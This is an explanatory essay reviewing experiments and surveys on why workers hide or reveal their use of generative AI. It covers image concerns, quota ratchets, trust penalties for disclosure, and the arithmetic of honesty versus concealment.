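Where AI is normal, the penalty might reverse. Molly Sands, who leads the Atlassian team behind the experiment, says that in the technology industry, if you don't use AI at all, you are "the one who has to explain yourself". She adds that most workers are in a different position.

The closest experimental evidence comes from hiring. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) reports an experiment in which recruiters compared pairs of invented CVs for jobs in graphic design, office assistance and software engineering. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points and helped offset disadvantages such as older age or less formal education. A certificate from a university or company was only moderately more useful than the candidate's own claim. The size of the benefit depended partly on the recruiter's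 background and use of AI.

So the same recruiter could prefer a designer who knows how to use AI and still think less of one of her posters because she used it. These judgments aren't necessarily inconsistent, because the CV is about future work with the tool, while the label on the poster raises the question of how much of it was hers. Candidates without AI skills lost interviews, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone thought less of work they had done by hand.

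The Microsoft experiment also found no sign that reviewers marked down engineers who wrote code without AI, even though almost every participant used AI to write code. If reviewers had marked them down, engineers who used AI would have scored higher. At the upper end of the interval, that advantage is only 0.061, which is too small for anyone to notice in a performance review.

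## Do workers use AI less when their use is visible?

The Microsoft engineers were comfortable with their managers knowing that they used AI, but workers who expect a penalty may use it less, even when it improves their work. Economists use the term "image concerns" for a worker's worry about how a visible choice will make them look to others. Such concerns should matter only when somebody can see the choice, so a researcher can measure them by changing who sees it. David Almog of Northwestern University did this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (revised March 2026).

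### Fifty blurred pictures

In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. He paid each $10 for a half-hour job and promised to invite 30% back to repeat it for $20. An HR specialist would help choose who returned by scoring every worker's anonymised results from 0 to 100. One worker later withdrew, leaving 449.

Workers sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After choosing a category, they saw an AI system's recommendation. If it differed from their answer, they could only keep their own or switch to the AI's. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time and that it sometimes missed images people find easy. On their own, they got about 55% right, and none was as accurate as the AI.

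Almog randomly varied what the HR specialist would see about each worker. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew which applied to them, and that the specialist had been told to favour whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI. In principle, then, they had no reason to reject a recommendation they believed.

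| | Evaluator sees accuracy only | Evaluator also sees AI reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed with them | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Over 50 images, the average worker whose reliance on AI was visible switched answers about two fewer times and made one or two more mistakes. She spent two seconds longer on each first answer, but the small improvement in those answers could easily be due to chance.

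Being watched made workers reject more of the AI's advice, but it didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. Almog took the results of workers whose reliance was private and reversed 14% of their switches at random. Their average gain from AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3-point gain of workers whose reliance was visible.

Visibility explains only part of why people underuse good advice. Workers whose reliance on AI was private still kept their own answer in 36% of disagreements, and they would have scored about 85% instead of 79% if they had always accepted the AI's answer. Visibility lowered scores by another 2.7 points. It reduced reliance by similar amounts among workers with more and less experience on the platform, and among women and men, so the experiment doesn't help explain why women at Gai's company took up AI more slowly.

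### What the workers were afraid of

Workers who hide their use of AI might fear looking lazy, unskilled or unsure of themselves. To find out which, Almog used the feedback that Upwork employers leave on a worker's profile, where future employers can read it. After the last image, he let workers choose one sentence for their feedback, praising their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement.

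Among workers whose reliance on AI was private, 57.3% chose effort, 30.8% skill and 11.9% confidence. Almog told the others that their feedback would also state whether they had used AI more or less than the average worker. Of these, 25.8% chose confidence, more than twice the share in the first group. They seem to have wanted to reassure future employers that they could make up their own minds. In a later questionnaire, workers ranked confidence last of the three traits for jobs in general but first for jobs with AI.

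The choice is better evidence than an ordinary survey answer, because workers expected the sentence to appear on their profiles. But Almog reminded the second group that heavy AI use might worry future employers, which could have created some of the fear he was measuring. Effort was still the most popular choice in both groups. The feedback never mentioned anyone's AI use, because Almog had promised to leave it out if any worker objected, and about 30% did.

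Fear of seeming unsure is a particularly plausible explanation in this task because workers answer before they see the AI's answer, so each switch is a recorded change of mind. An analyst who asks a chatbot for a first draft hasn't committed to anything yet, and may worry more about looking lazy. Evaluators in Reif and colleagues' experiments suspected AI users of being lazy.

Almog also tried to calm the fear by telling half of the workers whose reliance on the AI was visible that the specialist knew all the candidates had been carefully screened and had strong records on Upwork. These workers switched to the AI's answer 25.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those not told this, and their accuracy was just as low. Some workers said the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

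Almog intended the message to imitate a long working relationship, in which an evaluator already knows that a worker is good. The imitation is weak because the message praised every candidate equally, which gave no one an advantage in competing for the second job. The analyst's manager, by contrast, knows her individually. The result is therefore better evidence that a general statement of trust won't make staff relax than that a long working relationship won't.

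### Three recommendations for one mistake

When Almog made workers evaluators, they gave heavier AI users lower scores, which makes the workers' fear look less irrational. He invited 140 people back, 135 accepted, and 93 of them, all from the groups whose reliance had been visible, did the scoring. Each profile showed only a person's accuracy and AI reliance in the first job. A higher score made that person more likely to become the evaluator's partner, and the evaluator earned 25 cents for every correct answer the partner gave in the second job.

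Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about 1 point, and each extra percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36 points. Accepting three more recommendations lowered the score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Of the 70 evaluators who gave reliance a statistically detectable weight, 69 counted it against the worker.

They may have had some reason to. Reliance here means the share of images on which a worker switched answers, and a worker whose first answers were good would rarely need to, so high reliance partly indicates weak unaided skill. But the partner would have the same AI in the second job, and her accuracy with it was already on the profile.

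In Almog's model, such a penalty makes a worker less willing to switch to the AI's answer. She believes her own answer is right with probability p, and the AI is right with probability κ. If nobody sees her switch, she should switch whenever p is below κ. If she expects each switch to lose her the credit for λ correct answers, she should switch only when p is below κ − λ. With κ = 0.85 and λ = 0.36, she would keep any answer she was at least 49% sure of, even though the AI is right 85% of the time.

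Workers didn't follow this rule well, because they turned down advice more or less at random. Each switch they avoided lost them about 0.6 of a correct answer and spared them a penalty of only 0.36. Under their colleagues' scoring, the average worker whose reliance was private would have earned about 64 points, and the average worker whose reliance was visible about 63. Holding back to protect their image would have left workers slightly worse off, even with evaluators this suspicious.

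Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, found that people ignore AI advice and perform worse because of what others will think, even when those opinions can't affect their pay. A firm that promises to keep AI use out of pay decisions may therefore only partly reassure workers if colleagues can still see who uses AI.

### When the judge is a machine

If people use AI less because another person might think less of them, they should use it more when no person is judging. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested this with 208 Americans who wrote captions for 20 photographs of daily life. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. The researchers told half the participants that a graduate student would judge the captions, and the other half that ChatGPT would.

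Participants with a human judge pasted text into 10.4% of their captions, compared with 20.1% for those with ChatGPT as the judge. Pasting is only a rough sign of outside help, since someone could paste their own notes or retype a chatbot's sentence. The ChatGPT-judged half also wrote longer captions in less time, and their captions were of lower quality than the other half's at any given length.

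The doubling fits the idea that people expect a human judge to disapprove of AI. They may also care less about impressing a machine. Participants said a high score from a person would make them happier than one from ChatGPT (4.41 against 4.09 out of 5), so some of those who pasted text may have just wanted to finish quickly.

A larger experiment supports this second explanation. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, asked 1,491 volunteers to write a message encouraging donations to a food bank. Volunteers who cared less about food shortages spent 36 to 40 seconds (about 12–14%) less on the message when they expected an AI, rather than people, to assess it. Those who cared more wrote for just as long either way. Paying for good messages didn't close the gap, nor did telling unpaid volunteers that the AI would look for sympathy and emotional impact. The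 experiment measured effort but didn't record whether anyone used outside help.

Letting software assess their work could therefore make staff less embarrassed about using AI, but some of them would probably also try less hard. In both experiments, the assessor was either a machine or a stranger the writer would never meet again. The analyst's manager can ask her about the report on Monday, which probably restrains her more than being assessed by a graduate student restrained the caption writers.

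### Who reads the log?

Office software increasingly records what Almog's website recorded. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), vendors sell companies dashboards that show trends in AI adoption and how much people use AI in each application. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes a company that meters how many tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) its engineers use.

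Almog's website recorded every switch in all the groups, which differed only in what the HR specialist saw. A firm may therefore be able to keep logs for billing or security without discouraging AI use, as long as staff believe the people who rate them never see the logs. If managers do see them, use may fall. *Adoption Telemetry* points out that dashboards can't identify what kind of problem is causing low use, so a firm might respond by training people who already know how to use the tool.

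Explaining the purpose of a log helps in some settings. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, found that digital monitoring didn't change online workers' performance on average, but that they produced less when nobody explained why they were or weren't being monitored. However, Almog's workers knew exactly what the specialist would see and how the specialist would judge them, and their accuracy still fell.

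The analyst differs from Almog's workers in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Her job has no single measure of success, so a manager has more room to hold AI use against her. Almog thinks his experiment understates the problem in ordinary workplaces for this reason. But a count of her prompts is a poor measure of what the AI contributed, whereas Almog's workers knew the specialist would see a precise figure. She can also open a chatbot on her phone, so logging may lead her to hide her AI use without reducing it.

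Using less AI also lowered accuracy in the experiment because the AI was much better at the task than any worker. An analyst who relies less on a model that invents sources might produce a better report. If her employer monitors AI use to reward it, she has an incentive to use more AI. Almog's model predicts that workers in this position will accept recommendations they should reject, which would also lower accuracy.

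### Next year's quota

Almog fixed the number of second jobs in advance so that workers wouldn't fear that showing how useful the AI was would leave less work for them. Most employees have no such guarantee, so they may want to hide how much time AI saves them even if they don't care what their managers think of AI.

Trattner (2026), in *The question behind AI panic*, compares this with a problem that the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor described in 1911. Factories paid many workers for each item they made. If the workers found a faster method, the employer could cut the payment per item, and they would have to make more to earn the same amount. So they worked slowly on purpose, a practice known as "soldiering". Taylor wanted to stop it, but he recalled telling the men in his workshop that he would do the same in their place.

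Economists call this the ratchet effect, because each improvement that the employer discovers becomes the new minimum. Suppose the analyst has to write five reports a month and each takes four days, which fills her 20 working days. AI cuts the time to two days per report. If she says nothing, she finishes in ten days and has ten free. If she tells her manager, he doubles next year's quota to ten reports a month, and she works all 20 days again for the same salary. If she values a free day at £100, she loses the equivalent of £1,000 a month by telling him.

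If every additional report earns the firm £1,000, a better deal would be for the manager to set the quota at eight reports and raise the worker's pay by £700 a month. Her four free days and the £700 would together be worth £1,100 to her, and the firm would pay £700 and gain £3,000. But the manager would then know she can write ten reports. The next year he could raise the quota again without raising her pay, and if she expects that, she will keep quiet from the start.

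Whether workers hide improvements can depend on whether their employer can commit to future pay. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2015) cites two economists who disagreed because they made different assumptions about this. Gibbons showed that workers on piece rates, meaning a fixed payment per item, may hide improvements when employers can't commit. Lazear argued that the right set of piece rates prevents this when they can.

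Image concerns lead people to hide their use of AI, while the ratchet leads them to hide the time it saves. If the analyst fears only for her reputation, she may hide the AI but hand in the report after two days to get credit for the speed. If she fears a higher quota, she will hand it in on day four, even in a firm that celebrates AI. In practice the two motives can be hard to tell apart, because finishing in half the usual time also reveals the AI, so an analyst protecting her reputation may wait too.

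The evidence that office workers hide their time savings is only suggestive. Trattner cites a survey of 6,000 computer-based workers by Glean, a workplace AI company. Among those who said AI helped them do more and better work, 36% said they hid how much it helped. The Korean survey in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* found that workers saved a lot of time with AI, but the time they saved was almost unrelated to how much more they produced. The researchers suggest that people on fixed quotas keep the time for themselves, but didn't test whether anyone hid it from a manager.

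There is somewhat more evidence that employers raise their demands. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* reports an October 2026 poll of 1,068 full-time workers, in which 46% of AI users said they were expected to handle more after they began using it. Hubstaff, which commissioned the poll, sells software for tracking employees' time. Workloads can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI. Demands can rise without a manager announcing a new quota. In an interview with Counts, researchers at Berkeley's business school describe staff taking on more because AI makes it exciting, with the extra effort gradually becoming the standard.

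### Cutting pentagons in Sialkot

The best field evidence of workers keeping a useful technology from their employers comes from the football industry in Sialkot, Pakistan, which makes about 30 million balls a year. Workers there use a metal die to cut hexagons and pentagons from sheets of artificial leather. Atkin and colleagues invented a die that fits more pentagons on each sheet. It lowered total costs by about 1%, in an industry with average profit margins of 8%.

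In May 2012, the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. After 15 months, only five of those firms had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. The owners most often blamed resistance from employees. More than 90% of firms in the city paid piece rates, and the new die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning. The owner would keep the savings on leather and the cutter would earn less, so some cutters told their employers that the die was no good. One large firm that hadn't received a free die bought 40 of them. It paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus.

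In September 2013, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer at each of 15 randomly chosen firms about a month's earnings ($150 and $120) if they showed the owner that they could use the die. Sixteen other firms got only a reminder of the die's benefits. In each group, 13 firms had not yet adopted it. Within six months, five of the 13 firms offered the bonus had adopted the die, but none of the 13 given the reminder had. The die saved the median firm about $413 a month, more than the two payments combined.

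With so few firms, the size of the effect is uncertain, though it passed statistical tests designed for small samples. The payment compensated the worker, but it also required him to demonstrate the die in front of the owner. After that, cutters who had been criticising the die could hardly continue.

The cutters' case differs from a ratchet because they lost money when the die slowed them down, whereas the analyst fears a higher quota because AI speeds her up. The cutters' loss was also mostly temporary. With practice they became nearly as fast as before, so a single payment could cover it. In the example, a month's salary of £4,000 would compensate the analyst for only four months of the higher quota. NBER's *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology* (2015), a summary of the experiment, quotes the researchers' conclusion that workers need to expect a share of the gains. The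 analyst would need that share for as long as the higher quota lasted.

Owners in Sialkot relied on their cutters to know whether the die worked. Employers that log AI use also have to ask their workers whether it helps, because token counts don't measure time saved. The company in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* metered its engineers' use and still had to ask them, in an anonymous survey, how many hours the tools saved. Workers who expect a higher quota have a reason to understate that figure, even anonymously, because a manager can raise the target for a whole team.

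A log of prompts can also show how an expert does her job, which gives her another reason to be careful. Harvard's D3 institute summarises work by Cullen and colleagues on workers' resistance to AI systems that move knowledge and bargaining power away from them. These workers may welcome AI as a tool but object to teaching the firm how to manage without them.

Some countries are trying to make the promise that workers will share in the gains from AI more believable. On 2 October 2026, Norway's government and eight employer and union organisations signed an agreement that workers should benefit from those gains and have a say when firms introduce AI. According to Trattner, it guarantees nobody a pay rise. But 52.6% of Norwegian employees belong to a union, compared with 10% of American workers, so an analyst in Oslo would be more likely than one in Chicago to have a union to complain to if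 her quota doubled.

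## Does it pay a worker to be honest about using AI?

Whatever a union negotiates, the analyst still has to decide whether to tell her manager that AI drafted her report. In Atlassian's spring 2026 survey, roughly three in four American knowledge workers said they talked about their AI use with their manager and peers. But an Atlassian experiment found that people get fewer recommendations when they disclose AI use, so many of these workers are either taking a risk or less open than they say.

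Kurtuy (2026), in *The AI Workplace Audit*, reports very different results from the same spring. Novorésumé, a CV-writing company he co-founded, surveyed 1,000 American full-time workers, 86% of whom used AI for work. According to Shadow AI Watch (2026), 53% of the AI users were not transparent about using it.

### What counts as hiding it?

The two companies may have found much the same behaviour. In Novorésumé's survey, only 23% of the AI users who weren't transparent said their manager had no idea, or about 12% of all its AI users. The others presumably had managers who knew something. A worker who has mentioned that she uses ChatGPT, but not that it wrote half of a report, can truthfully call herself open in one survey and less than transparent in another. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of how professionals present AI-assisted work, describes this kind of selective openness. Professionals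 resisted letting AI blur who they appeared to be, but freely obscured what they had actually done.

How open people are about using AI also depends on who they would be telling. Some people in Wei and colleagues' survey would tell colleagues but not clients, and one lecturer wouldn't share a failed AI experiment with colleagues who "are in love with AI". Atlassian asked about managers and peers, so the three in four it reported could include people who don't tell clients.

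Many people who keep quiet about using AI don't think of it as hiding. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* describes a survey by the software company Slingshot in which 45% of employees did not disclose their AI use. Those aged 18 to 28 feared judgement (47%) or seeming to cut corners (44%), but 57% of those aged 45 to 60 saw no need to mention it. Some surveys don't separate workers who lied about using AI from those who never thought to bring it up. HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* reports that 57% of workers had avoided revealing their AI use or had not been transparent about it, based on a KPMG and University of Melbourne study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries.

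Many workers may neither hide their AI use nor discuss it openly. In HRreview's *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’*, a third of more than 1,500 British workers said they didn't tell bosses or senior colleagues about their AI use, while only 13% discussed it openly with senior staff. A journalist could report the share who keep quiet as either a third or 87%, depending on whether they count the workers in between.

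Survey results on forbidden tools vary even more. According to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), almost one in ten of the 25,000 British workers Deloitte surveyed had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports a survey by the software company PagerDuty in which 66% of office professionals had done work with AI tools that they thought were not permitted. Office professionals probably use AI more than other workers, and a worker may think a tool is not permitted just because nobody has approved it. Cyberhaven, a data security firm, avoided the problem of wording by tracking data movements at hundreds of companies, and found that a third of employees used AI through personal accounts.

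Asking the same question twice avoids some of these difficulties. WalkMe, a software company, asked American workers in 2025 and again in 2026 whether they had passed off AI-generated work as their own. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* that the share who admitted it fell from 48.7% to 32.5%. In 2025, 48.8% of respondents had also hidden their AI use to avoid judgement, including 53.4% of top executives (Fortune, 2025). WalkMe attributes the fall in admissions to people becoming more comfortable with AI. But some workers may have stopped thinking of AI text as anybody else's work, and so would admit to less without having changed what they do.

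### Would they tell a researcher?

A worker who hides her AI use from her manager may also hide it in a survey. People tend to give answers that make them look good, even anonymously, which is called social desirability bias. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas tested for it in *Underreporting of AI use* (2024) by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but the students put the figure for their peers at about 90%. Both answers described the same population, so on average they should have been close.

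Concealment may not explain the whole gap between the AI use students report for themselves and for their friends. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas says that the researchers asked students to think of a representative friend, and some may have thought of a friend who never stops talking about ChatGPT. The researchers then showed other students the results and asked for explanations. According to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*, these students mostly mentioned shame and worries about seeming incompetent.

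Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment, which doesn't depend on guesses about friends. Half the participants see a list of harmless statements and say only how many apply to them. The other half see the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as "I have used AI to cheat". If the first half average 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30% must have cheated, though no individual has admitted it. Among Vietnamese undergraduates in 2023, this method indicated almost three times as much AI cheating as direct questions did.

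The bias is probably smaller at work, because most office workers who use AI aren't breaking a rule, as students who cheat are. Some workers still feel the same shame. Employment Hero, which sells HR software, surveyed 5,454 workers in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand in April and May 2026, and 52% of Generation Z respondents said using AI for part of their job felt like cheating. People also like to describe themselves as open, so Atlassian's figure of three in four is more likely to be too high than too low.

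Anyone can look up whether a published academic paper discloses AI use, which isn't possible with office work. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 81% of 816 researchers had used AI for some part of their research, and a review of more than 2,000 articles on medical education in which only 2.5% carried any statement about AI. The two groups are different, and publishers generally exempt help with language alone, but many authors must still have used AI in ways that the rules cover without disclosing it.

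### Ninety-two managers and a label

The analyst needs to know whether keeping quiet would get her a better rating. Cathy Yang, David Restrepo Amariles and two colleagues tested this at a major consulting firm in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*. They hired two master's students with consulting experience to act as junior analysts and respond to requests for proposals from four invented clients. For each request, the students wrote a research brief of six to eleven pages without AI, then revised it with ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5. That model is now outdated, so the size of its contribution tells us little about today's systems, but the managers' reactions to being told about it may still be relevant.

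The managers, who worked in legal, audit and advisory roles, judged the briefs during training sessions on generative AI. Each read both versions of one or two briefs in random order, rated their quality from 1 to 7 and estimated how many hours the students had spent on each. The researchers randomly split the managers between two rooms. In one room, 43 managers saw labels showing which version the students had made with ChatGPT, while the 49 in the other room saw no labels.

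| | No labels | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who thought the students had used ChatGPT for the ChatGPT version | 78% | 84% |
| Managers who thought so for the version without ChatGPT | 73% | 44% |
| Rated quality of the ChatGPT version, compared with the other | +0.39 | +0.17 |
| Estimated hours for the ChatGPT version, compared with the other | 8% more | 26% fewer |

Managers who saw no labels couldn't tell which versions the students had used ChatGPT for. They thought the students had used AI on most of the briefs, and were hardly more likely to think so when it was true. They rated the ChatGPT versions about 0.4 standard deviations higher and credited the students with about the same number of hours (the 8% difference could easily be chance), so an analyst who used ChatGPT and said nothing would have benefited.

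Managers who saw the labels gave the students less credit for effort. They thought the ChatGPT version had taken about a quarter less time, but it had taken longer by design, because the students made it by revising a finished brief. The managers' guess would have been sensible for most AI-assisted work. They were also poor at estimating hours in general. On average they guessed nearly 16 hours for a brief, and one guessed 200, when a version without ChatGPT had taken about four. The researchers worry that managers who underestimate the time will assign more work for the same pay.

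It is less clear whether the labels also lowered the rating for quality. The researchers conclude that the advantage of using ChatGPT vanished once managers knew about it, because +0.17 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But +0.17 is also hard to distinguish from +0.39, the advantage when managers didn't know. The difference is 0.22 points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of 0.18. A study with several hundred managers might find that most of the advantage remains when managers know.

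Among managers who saw labels, 44% thought the students had used ChatGPT on briefs truthfully labelled as made without it. HEC Paris (2025) misreports this in its press release, writing that 44% of managers suspected ChatGPT "when AI use was disclosed", although those briefs were labelled as made without AI. It also gives the number of managers as 130, but that is how many took part in the training, and only 92 completed the experiment.

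The 44% is usually taken as a measure of distrust, and some of it probably is, since the managers didn't know the students and were at a session about generative AI. But seven of the 43 managers also said that the students hadn't used ChatGPT on a brief whose label said they had. Few people would disbelieve an admission of AI use, so these managers probably missed the label or forgot it. If as many missed or forgot the label on the other briefs, disbelief would account for a good deal less than 44%.

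Disclosure did have one benefit. Managers rated, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to let analysts use ChatGPT for each section of a brief. Among managers who saw no labels, each extra point of worry about errors and leaks of confidential information lowered that willingness by about half a point. Worry made almost no difference among those who saw labels. Anxious managers may be readier to permit AI if they can see where it was used. But the whole team would benefit from that permission, while only the analyst who disclosed would lose credit for her hours.

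### Softer words

Workers who are honest about using AI can lose trust as well as credit for their hours. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in each one disclosing AI use reduced trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had graded with AI, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

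In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted a worker less for disclosing AI use even when she said that she had used it only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, even though a statement required by a rule reveals nothing about the worker's character. This fits the researchers' view that people object to the use of AI itself as an improper way to do the job.

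Trust fell furthest when a third party revealed that somebody had used AI, which Schilke told Ober is "the worst possible outcome". In their article for the University of Arizona, he and Reimann suggest that being upfront may therefore be the better policy. That conclusion depends on how likely exposure is. Their experiments compared people who had already been exposed with people who had disclosed, but a worker deciding whether to disclose doesn't know whether anyone would find out.

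### What are the odds?

Suppose the analyst's standing with her manager is worth 100 points if she says nothing and nobody finds out, 80 if she discloses, and 60 if she says nothing and is exposed. The 20-point loss for disclosure is close to what Schilke and Reimann found. The 60 is invented, and is based only on their finding that exposure is worse. If the chance of exposure is q, silence is worth 100(1 − q) + 60q on average, or 100 − 40q. This is less than the 80 points for disclosure only if q is above one half.

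Let S be the value to a worker of hiding AI use that is never discovered, E the value if it is exposed, and D the value of disclosing it. If q is the probability of exposure, the worker is better off being honest when q is greater than (S − D) / (S − E). Whether this holds depends a great deal on the firm.

| Situation | Silence | Disclosure | Exposure | Honesty pays if the chance of exposure is above |
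|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting example | 100 | 80 | 60 | 50% |
| The firm dismisses people who concealed AI use | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20% |
| Colleagues hardly mind AI | 100 | 95 | 60 | 12.5% |
| The manager already suspects most silent people | 85 | 80 | 60 | 20% |
| The firm bans AI and treats disclosure as a confession | 100 | 60 | 60 | 100% |

Few workers who use AI for an ordinary report have a one-in-two chance of being found out. The managers at the consulting firm couldn't identify the ChatGPT briefs by reading them, and Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer, told Claims Journal that employers often lack evidence when staff use ChatGPT on their own phones. For a single report, staying silent is probably better for the analyst's reputation, unless her firm punishes concealment severely or hardly minds AI use.

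Workers who hide their AI use do sometimes get caught, however. Gloucestershire Police dismissed a member of staff for using AI against its rules and getting round blocked sites with personal accounts. That case belongs in the last row of the table, because an employee who admits to breaking a ban may lose as much as one who is caught. Bans therefore give workers the weakest reason to be honest. Freelancers in Hwang and colleagues' study often said they would keep quiet under a client's ban because disclosure would only confirm the misconduct.

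A worker also writes many reports over a career, and each one raises the chance that somebody finds out. Suppose the analyst earns her points every month, there is a 10% chance of exposure each month, and once exposed she stays at 60. Over a year, she earns about 1,007 points on average if she stays silent and 960 if she discloses, even though somebody will probably have found out by then, because she keeps full credit until they do. Over two years, she earns about 1,808 if she stays silent and 1,920 if she discloses. Disclosure comes out ahead after about 16 months. Somebody who expects to stay with a firm for a decade has much more reason to be honest than a contractor who leaves after a few months, provided that the manager doesn't forgive or forget the exposure.

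### When everyone is a suspect

In the fourth row of the table, the manager suspects that some silent analysts use AI. If he thinks three-quarters of them do, as most managers at the consulting firm did about the briefs, he might give every silent analyst the weighted average of the credit due to non-users (100) and users (80), which is 85. An analyst who used AI then gains only five points by staying silent, so she should disclose if the chance of exposure is above one in five.

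Suspecting that a worker used AI may affect a manager's judgement less than being told so. A manager can report that he suspects AI and still admire the brief, and the consulting experiment didn't measure how much suspicion alone lowered ratings. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, disclosure reduced trust even when people already knew that AI was involved. An explicit statement may draw attention to something the manager would otherwise have been willing to ignore.

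Economists have a well-known argument, called unravelling, that a manager should be able to learn how much each worker relied on AI even if no rule requires disclosure. Suppose five analysts hand in equally good reports, and a fully informed manager would give them 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 points of credit, depending on how much the AI did. If nobody tells him anything, he gives each of them the average, 80. The analyst who deserves 100 therefore gains by showing him how she worked. The average for the other four is then 75, so the analysts who deserve 90 and 80 gain by showing him too. That leaves two with an average of 65, so the one who deserves 70 also discloses, and the manager can infer that the last deserves 60.

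This process depends on proof. The analyst who deserves 100 starts it by showing that she wrote the report unaided, but in most offices she can only say so, and anyone else can say the same. Suppose that 44% of managers disbelieve her, as in the consulting experiment, and treat her as an AI user worth 80. She gets about 91 on average, which is more than the 85 she would get for silence. Colleagues who did use AI can also get 91 by making the same claim. The more of them do so, the less managers believe anyone who denies using AI, until a denial is worth no more than silence and nobody has a reason to start the process.

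Managers have good reason to believe workers who admit using AI, because hardly anyone would admit it falsely where AI users lose credit. This puts honest workers in the double bind that Niszczota and Grützner described. A firm could change this by checking claims against evidence such as drafts or a document's edit history, though somebody could still type out a chatbot's text by hand.

### Only if asked

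Unravelling also requires managers to think worse of workers who don't say whether they used AI. Freelancers mostly assume that their clients don't think this way. Hwang and colleagues interviewed 41 freelancers about how they disclose AI use. The largest group, 16 people (39%), mentioned AI only if the client asked. Nine disclosed it with reassurances, such as saying they had made the final decisions themselves, and eight decided case by case. Five told clients at the outset, and three avoided disclosing it.

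By the analyst's arithmetic, waiting until her manager asks seems to let her do well without lying. If he asks half the time and she always answers truthfully, she gets 80 when he asks and 100 when he doesn't, an average of 90. But admitting she used AI only when asked may look like concealment, which could reduce what she gets by more than volunteering it would have.

Most of the freelancers weren't making this calculation, though. Hwang and colleagues report that few kept quiet out of fear, and many found it awkward to bring up something so ordinary. They also thought there was little to reveal. In a follow-up survey of 100 freelancers, 63.5% believed clients could usually spot AI use from the work alone, and one interviewee took a client's silence as tacit approval. Clients rated their own confidence in spotting it at only 3.11 out of 5.

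Of the 145 clients surveyed, 25.9% wanted freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would. However, 40.7% of clients thought disclosure unnecessary, so clients often won't mind if a freelancer keeps quiet. No interviewee described an open conflict with a client over AI, which supports one interviewee's view that it is better to ask for forgiveness than permission.

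Some of this silence is needless. In the survey, 78% of clients allowed AI but 66% of freelancers thought their clients did, though a gap that size could be chance. Freelancers also have less to lose than the analyst if they are found out. If a client is angry, a freelancer may lose a fee and find another client, and one told the researchers that it doesn't matter much once you get the next contract.

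### Honest people who get it wrong

So far the analyst has known exactly what she could disclose. People often don't. A study from Erasmus University Rotterdam concluded that people are "commonly blind" to how much generative AI influences their work, according to Lomax, in *How blind are workers to GenAI’s influence?*

Skulmowski (2024) distinguishes two ways in which people working with AI misreport their own share. In what he calls the placebo effect, people helped by AI overestimate their own ability, during the task or afterwards. In the ghostwriter effect, people know that the AI contributed but don't disclose it. The name comes from *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, in which Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) found that people who had AI write personalised texts didn't feel that they owned the texts but still named themselves as the authors.

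Only the placebo effect is clearly an honest mistake. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe the ghostwriter effect more charitably than Skulmowski does. In their account, the AI's contribution fades into the background until the writer plays it down. A manager who discovers that a worker didn't disclose the AI's contribution will rarely be able to tell which description fits.

Workers who want to be honest may also misremember what the AI did. In *The AI Memory Gap*, participants came up with five solutions to a problem, each in a few keywords, and then wrote a sentence developing each one. They did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, the researchers asked them who had supplied each idea and who had written each sentence. Participants made the most mistakes when they had done one step alone and the other with the chatbot, which is how much office work is done. Remembering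 who did what is harder still for someone writing a disclosure statement for a report that took a month.

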